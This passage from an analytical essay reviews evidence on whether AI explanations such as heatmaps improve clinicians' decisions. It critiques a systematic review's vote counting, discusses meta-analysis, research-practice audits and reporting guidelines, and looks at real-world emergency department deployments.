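| Diagnosis and other decisions | 36 | 34 | 23 |
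| Usefulness in practice | 23 | 22 | 20 |
| Safety when the AI is wrong | 11 | 6 | 2 |

Explanations did best on usefulness, which researchers mostly measured by asking clinicians for ratings, and worst on safety. Both favourable safety results came from one research group, in studies of 10 and 16 clinicians. In one study, clinicians saw arguments for and against a diagnosis, and in the other they saw similar past cases.

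The median study had ten clinicians, and 33 of the 51 studies had ten or fewer. The review reports a total of 861 clinicians, but this includes the 118 participants in the largest study, who had no medical expertise.

The figure of 34 studies that measured decisions is also doubtful, because the review elsewhere classifies 21 of the 51 studies as opinion surveys or visual checks by specialists, with no diagnostic task or measure of behaviour. That leaves at most 30 that could have measured decisions.

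### Why counting positive studies misleads

Vote counting, which tallies how many studies favour a treatment, is only as reliable as the comparisons in those studies. Ud Din and colleagues accepted comparisons with no AI as well as comparisons with unexplained AI. They counted as positive a study by Jin and colleagues in which 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours on MRI scans. The review reports that accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5% with AI and heatmaps. But the neurosurgeons reached 87.7% with the AI's advice alone, so the heatmaps added only 0.8 points, which was not statistically significant. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) reports the same pattern in an experiment outside medicine, where the AI's predictions improved people's decisions but its explanations did not significantly improve them further.

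A vote count also ignores the size of an effect and the precision of the estimate, so a study of four radiologists counts as much as one of 76 dermatologists. If explanations help slightly and each study has a 15% chance of detecting the benefit, about 85 studies in 100 will report no significant effect, and a vote count will make explanations look ineffective.

Publication bias has the opposite effect on the count. Suppose 100 teams test a worthless heatmap and each measures five unrelated outcomes. About 12 teams will find a significant benefit on at least one outcome by chance, since $1-0.975^5 \approx 0.12$. If all 12 publish, along with one in ten of the other 88, a reviewer will find about 21 studies, and 57% of them will report a benefit. Nobody knows how many unsuccessful pilots of explanations remain unpublished. Ud Din and colleagues could not have counted them because they included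 only peer-reviewed papers.

The reviewers also rated only eight studies as having a low risk of bias. According to the review, two of the eight compared diagnoses made with advice alone to diagnoses made with advice and an explanation. One was the neurosurgeons' study, and the other was the breast ultrasound study by Rezaeian and colleagues, in which accuracy fell. The ratings partly reflect sample size, because the reviewers automatically rated any study with fewer than ten clinicians as high risk. A small sample makes a result imprecise but doesn't by itself bias it.

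Several important studies are missing from the review's 51 studies, including the chest X-ray experiment by Kayser and colleagues, both studies of dermatologists and the sonographer study. These omissions weaken the review's conclusion that explanations based on examples or medical concepts are more promising than heatmaps. The review's strongest evidence for example-based explanations is the study of 118 people without medical expertise. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, which appeared after the review's search, similar images made lay people follow the AI slightly more, whether it was right or wrong.

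### No pooled estimate for clinicians

Reviews that compare explained with unexplained AI are less favourable. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, found 13 studies of how explanations affect performance. Five reported an improvement, six no effect and two a worse result than with unexplained AI. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* describes a review by Rosenbacke and colleagues of ten studies on trust, in which five found an increase, three found no significant effect and two found that trust could rise or fall. These are still vote counts, but they come closer to measuring whether explanations help.

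In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026) reviewed 140 studies of clinicians working with AI, 86% of which reported positive findings. They warn against treating this figure as an estimate of how well such collaboration works, because the studies measured different outcomes, from accuracy to user acceptance. Explanations or displays of uncertainty featured in 53 of the studies. Of these, 38 reported that such features made the AI easier to interpret or improved accuracy, and 22 found that the format mattered, with some formats adding mental effort or causing over-reliance. At least seven studies must therefore have reported both.

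A meta-analysis avoids some of the problems of vote counting by averaging the effects themselves. In its simplest form, it weights each study's estimate $\hat\theta_i$ by the inverse of its squared standard error:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum_i w_i\hat\theta_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{\mathrm{SE}_i^2}$$

A meta-analysis would give the dermatologists' gain in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* about 40 times the weight of the heatmap result from Xu and colleagues' physicians, because the dermatologists' result has a much narrower interval. A vote count would weight the two equally. The weights in the meta-analysis would be more even if the analyst allowed the effect to differ between clinical tasks.

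No meta-analysis seems to have isolated the effect of explanations on clinicians' decisions. Ud Din and colleagues judged that the studies they reviewed differed too much to combine. The closest meta-analysis is a general one by Schemmer and colleagues, which *Explain To Decide* (2023) summarises. Schemmer and colleagues covered 44 studies from nine papers and found that people performed better with AI that included explanations than with no AI, but not significantly better than with the AI's output alone. This matches the pattern in the larger medical experiments, although most of the evidence in the meta-analysis isn't about clinicians.

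*Explainable AI in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), which is labelled a meta-analysis, reports that clinicians' trust scores were 12 to 18 percentage points higher in studies that combined accurate models with faithful explanations than in studies that didn't measure explanation quality. The two groups of studies also differed in their models, tasks and clinicians, and any of these differences could account for the gap.

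### Two audits of research practice

Peters and Carman (2023), in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, checked 220 user studies published between 2012 and mid-2022. They accepted almost any reason for a sample size, including a limited budget or the size of earlier studies, but 88.2% of the papers gave none. In 150 papers (68.2%), the researchers drew at least one conclusion that went beyond the people they had studied, for example by writing that "people prefer" a type of explanation when they had shown only that their participants did. Of these papers, 127 gave no reason for their sample size.

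Only 5% of the papers were labelled preliminary, pilot or exploratory. The true share is probably higher, because Peters and Carman excluded papers with five or fewer participants and papers that offered only a preliminary analysis. Their test for overgeneralising was strict, since one broad sentence was enough to fail an otherwise careful paper. Only 23 of the studies were aimed at experts in a field such as medicine or law, so the percentages may not apply to studies with clinicians.

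Most papers on explanation methods contain no user study. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in the Scopus database. They searched titles and abstracts for phrases such as "user evaluation" and "human experiment", and read the 253 papers that remained. Only 128, or 0.7% of the total, had tested an explanation on people.

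That figure is almost certainly too low. The search terms didn't include "user study", the most common name for such work, and would miss an abstract with only the words "seven radiologists rated the heatmaps". Peters and Carman found 220 user studies in a shorter period. Suh and colleagues point out that even if the true count were ten times theirs, only 7% of papers would have tested explanations on people.

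Their reading of the 128 papers may be more useful than the percentage. Thirteen papers didn't report how many people took part. Many didn't say who the participants were or whether they knew the researchers. Some only asked participants whether the method was explainable, and others compared it with an explanation that contained obvious errors.

### What the guidelines ask for

Two guidelines cover the stage between a laboratory pilot and a large trial. *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) introduced one of them, DECIDE-AI, for small studies in which an AI's advice affects the care of real patients. The team surveyed experts in two rounds, showed them the first round's results before the second, and kept only items that at least 80% of a final panel approved. The guideline has 17 items specific to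 AI and 10 general ones.

The guideline covers whether the tool is useful on a small scale, whether it is safe, how people work with it, and what a larger trial would need. According to the checklist reproduced in *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* (2025), researchers should identify the study as an early clinical evaluation in its title, and describe the intended users and where the tool fits into patients' care. Vasey and colleagues also stress that changes to the software during a study and differences between users can alter the results.

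DECIDE-AI has no item on whether clinicians can interpret the AI's output. *New reporting guidelines for healthcare AIs released*, a trade press summary, explains that the guideline's developers considered one but left it out because a tool may be clinically valuable even if its output can't be interpreted. They also left out trust because there is no commonly accepted way to measure it. A hospital can therefore follow the guideline fully without learning whether its heatmaps help clinicians.

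*Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* (Brankovic, Cook and colleagues, 2025) presents a 14-item checklist specifically for evaluating explanations. The items begin with the explanation's purpose. Clinicians then use four-point scales to rate how relevant, coherent and actionable the explanation is. The developers advise against adding up these ratings, because an explanation can be relevant without being actionable. For example, a long hospital stay may be a sign of risk, but a doctor can't undo it. Other items cover the explanation's correctness, its stability when the model or method changes, possible bias and known limitations.

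The checklist should make papers easier to compare, but a developer could complete it without testing whether explanations improve decisions, because no item requires reporting clinicians' accuracy both with advice alone and with advice plus an explanation. The coherence rating and the suggested overlap scores for images measure plausibility, not faithfulness. The troubleshooting item, for which developers compare explanations of the model's right and wrong outputs, may be the most useful for predicting over-reliance.

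Brankovic and colleagues call the checklist provisional and plan a wider survey of experts. Researchers have started to use it, for instance in *Exploring the potential of XAI methods in generating clinically meaningful explanations*, a 2026 study of blood sugar prediction. However, *A generative AI multi-agent framework with integrated XAI governance for cancer diagnostics*, also from 2026, notes that the checklist still needs testing in clinical settings.

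### Heatmaps in two emergency departments

Very few studies have observed clinicians using anything like an explanation on real patients. *Deployment of artificial intelligence for radiographic diagnosis of COVID-19 pneumonia* (Carlile, Hurt and colleagues, 2020) reports one that put heatmaps of chest X-rays on the screens of two emergency departments in San Diego in spring 2020. For a month, remote research assistants asked physicians three short questions about individual X-rays, and collected 202 responses from 45 physicians.

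In 41 of the 202 responses (20%), the physician said that the heatmap had contributed to a decision. The physician said it affected the treatment plan in 12 of these responses, the choice of tests in 11 and the final diagnosis in 6. Several physicians said they had ordered a COVID-19 test because of the heatmap, and that some of these tests were positive. The study didn't measure diagnoses with and without the tool, so it can't support a claim of benefit or of no effect. Ud Din and colleagues misreport it as finding that physicians didn't change their diagnoses.

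The physicians' reports may also be unreliable. Answering was optional, so enthusiastic physicians may have answered more often, and a physician may not know whether a patch of colour influenced her. Nobody checked whether the changed decisions were right.

Even a perfect version of this study would have provided little evidence about explanations, because its overlays were advice about the patient, like a detector's boxes. They were the model's own output, colouring each pixel by its estimated probability of pneumonia, though the review describes them as Grad-CAM. Carlile and colleagues chose a map instead of a single number so that physicians would weigh it against the rest of the clinical picture.

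Other evidence from routine care has similar gaps. *Hospital-wide survey of clinical experience with artificial intelligence* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2023) covers doctors at a Korean hospital that in March 2020 had introduced software for detecting lesions on chest X-rays. The doctors had long experience of the tool, but the survey collected their opinions and did not test an explanation. Ud Din and colleagues also describe a study in which explanations accompanied AI that graded narrowed neck arteries. Diagnosis improved at three centres, but they mention no comparison with the AI's advice alone.

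*AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support*, a 2026 review of AI for scans at the bedside or in the clinic, found that 15 of 20 studies didn't mention explanations. Two showed them to users, and none tested whether users understood them or changed a decision because of them.

None of these studies isolates the effect of an explanation on the care of real patients. Ud Din and colleagues also found no study that followed clinicians long enough to show whether they learn when to trust an AI, tire of its explanations or lose their own skills.

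### What laboratory studies miss

A reader in an experiment has agreed to spend an hour looking at the display, but a doctor in an emergency department may have only a few seconds, and may never look at an explanation that she would have found helpful in a quiet room. In San Diego, the heatmap took an average of four minutes to appear, and some physicians had probably made up their minds by then. Time pressure could also increase reliance, if a bright patch on the heatmap gives a tired doctor a reason to stop searching.

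Habituation could also make explanations either less useful or more useful. Most pilot participants are seeing the explanation for the first time, when it is likely to attract the most attention. After 2,000 cases, a radiologist may ignore it, or she may have learned that the colour always spreads over the heart when the model's output is unreliable, which no one could discover from 20 cases.

Participants in laboratory studies face no legal liability. They lose a point or a bonus if they reject correct advice, whereas a doctor who does so may have to defend the decision in court. If the hospital stores the heatmap, the record could show that it highlighted the tumour she dismissed. That might lead her to follow the AI more often, or to order an extra scan to protect herself. Labels may also affect decisions. The words "for investigational use only" on the San Diego heatmaps may have made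 physicians less willing to act on them.

Rare errors are the hardest to reproduce in an experiment. Experiments often make the advice wrong on about 30% of cases, so readers soon learn to expect mistakes. If 1% of women at a screening clinic have breast cancer and the AI misses one cancer in ten, a radiologist will encounter a cancer the AI missed about once in 1,000 mammograms, after hundreds of cases in which agreeing with the AI was safe. A heatmap that keeps her alert in an experiment may not do so in the clinic.

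A hospital could test whether heatmaps help radiologists catch cancers the AI misses by showing them the AI's advice on every mammogram and adding heatmaps to a random subset. But if radiologists accept 40% of the AI's misses with advice alone and 25% with heatmaps, the hospital would need about 150 cancers missed by the AI in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At one miss per 1,000 mammograms, that would require about 300,000 mammograms.
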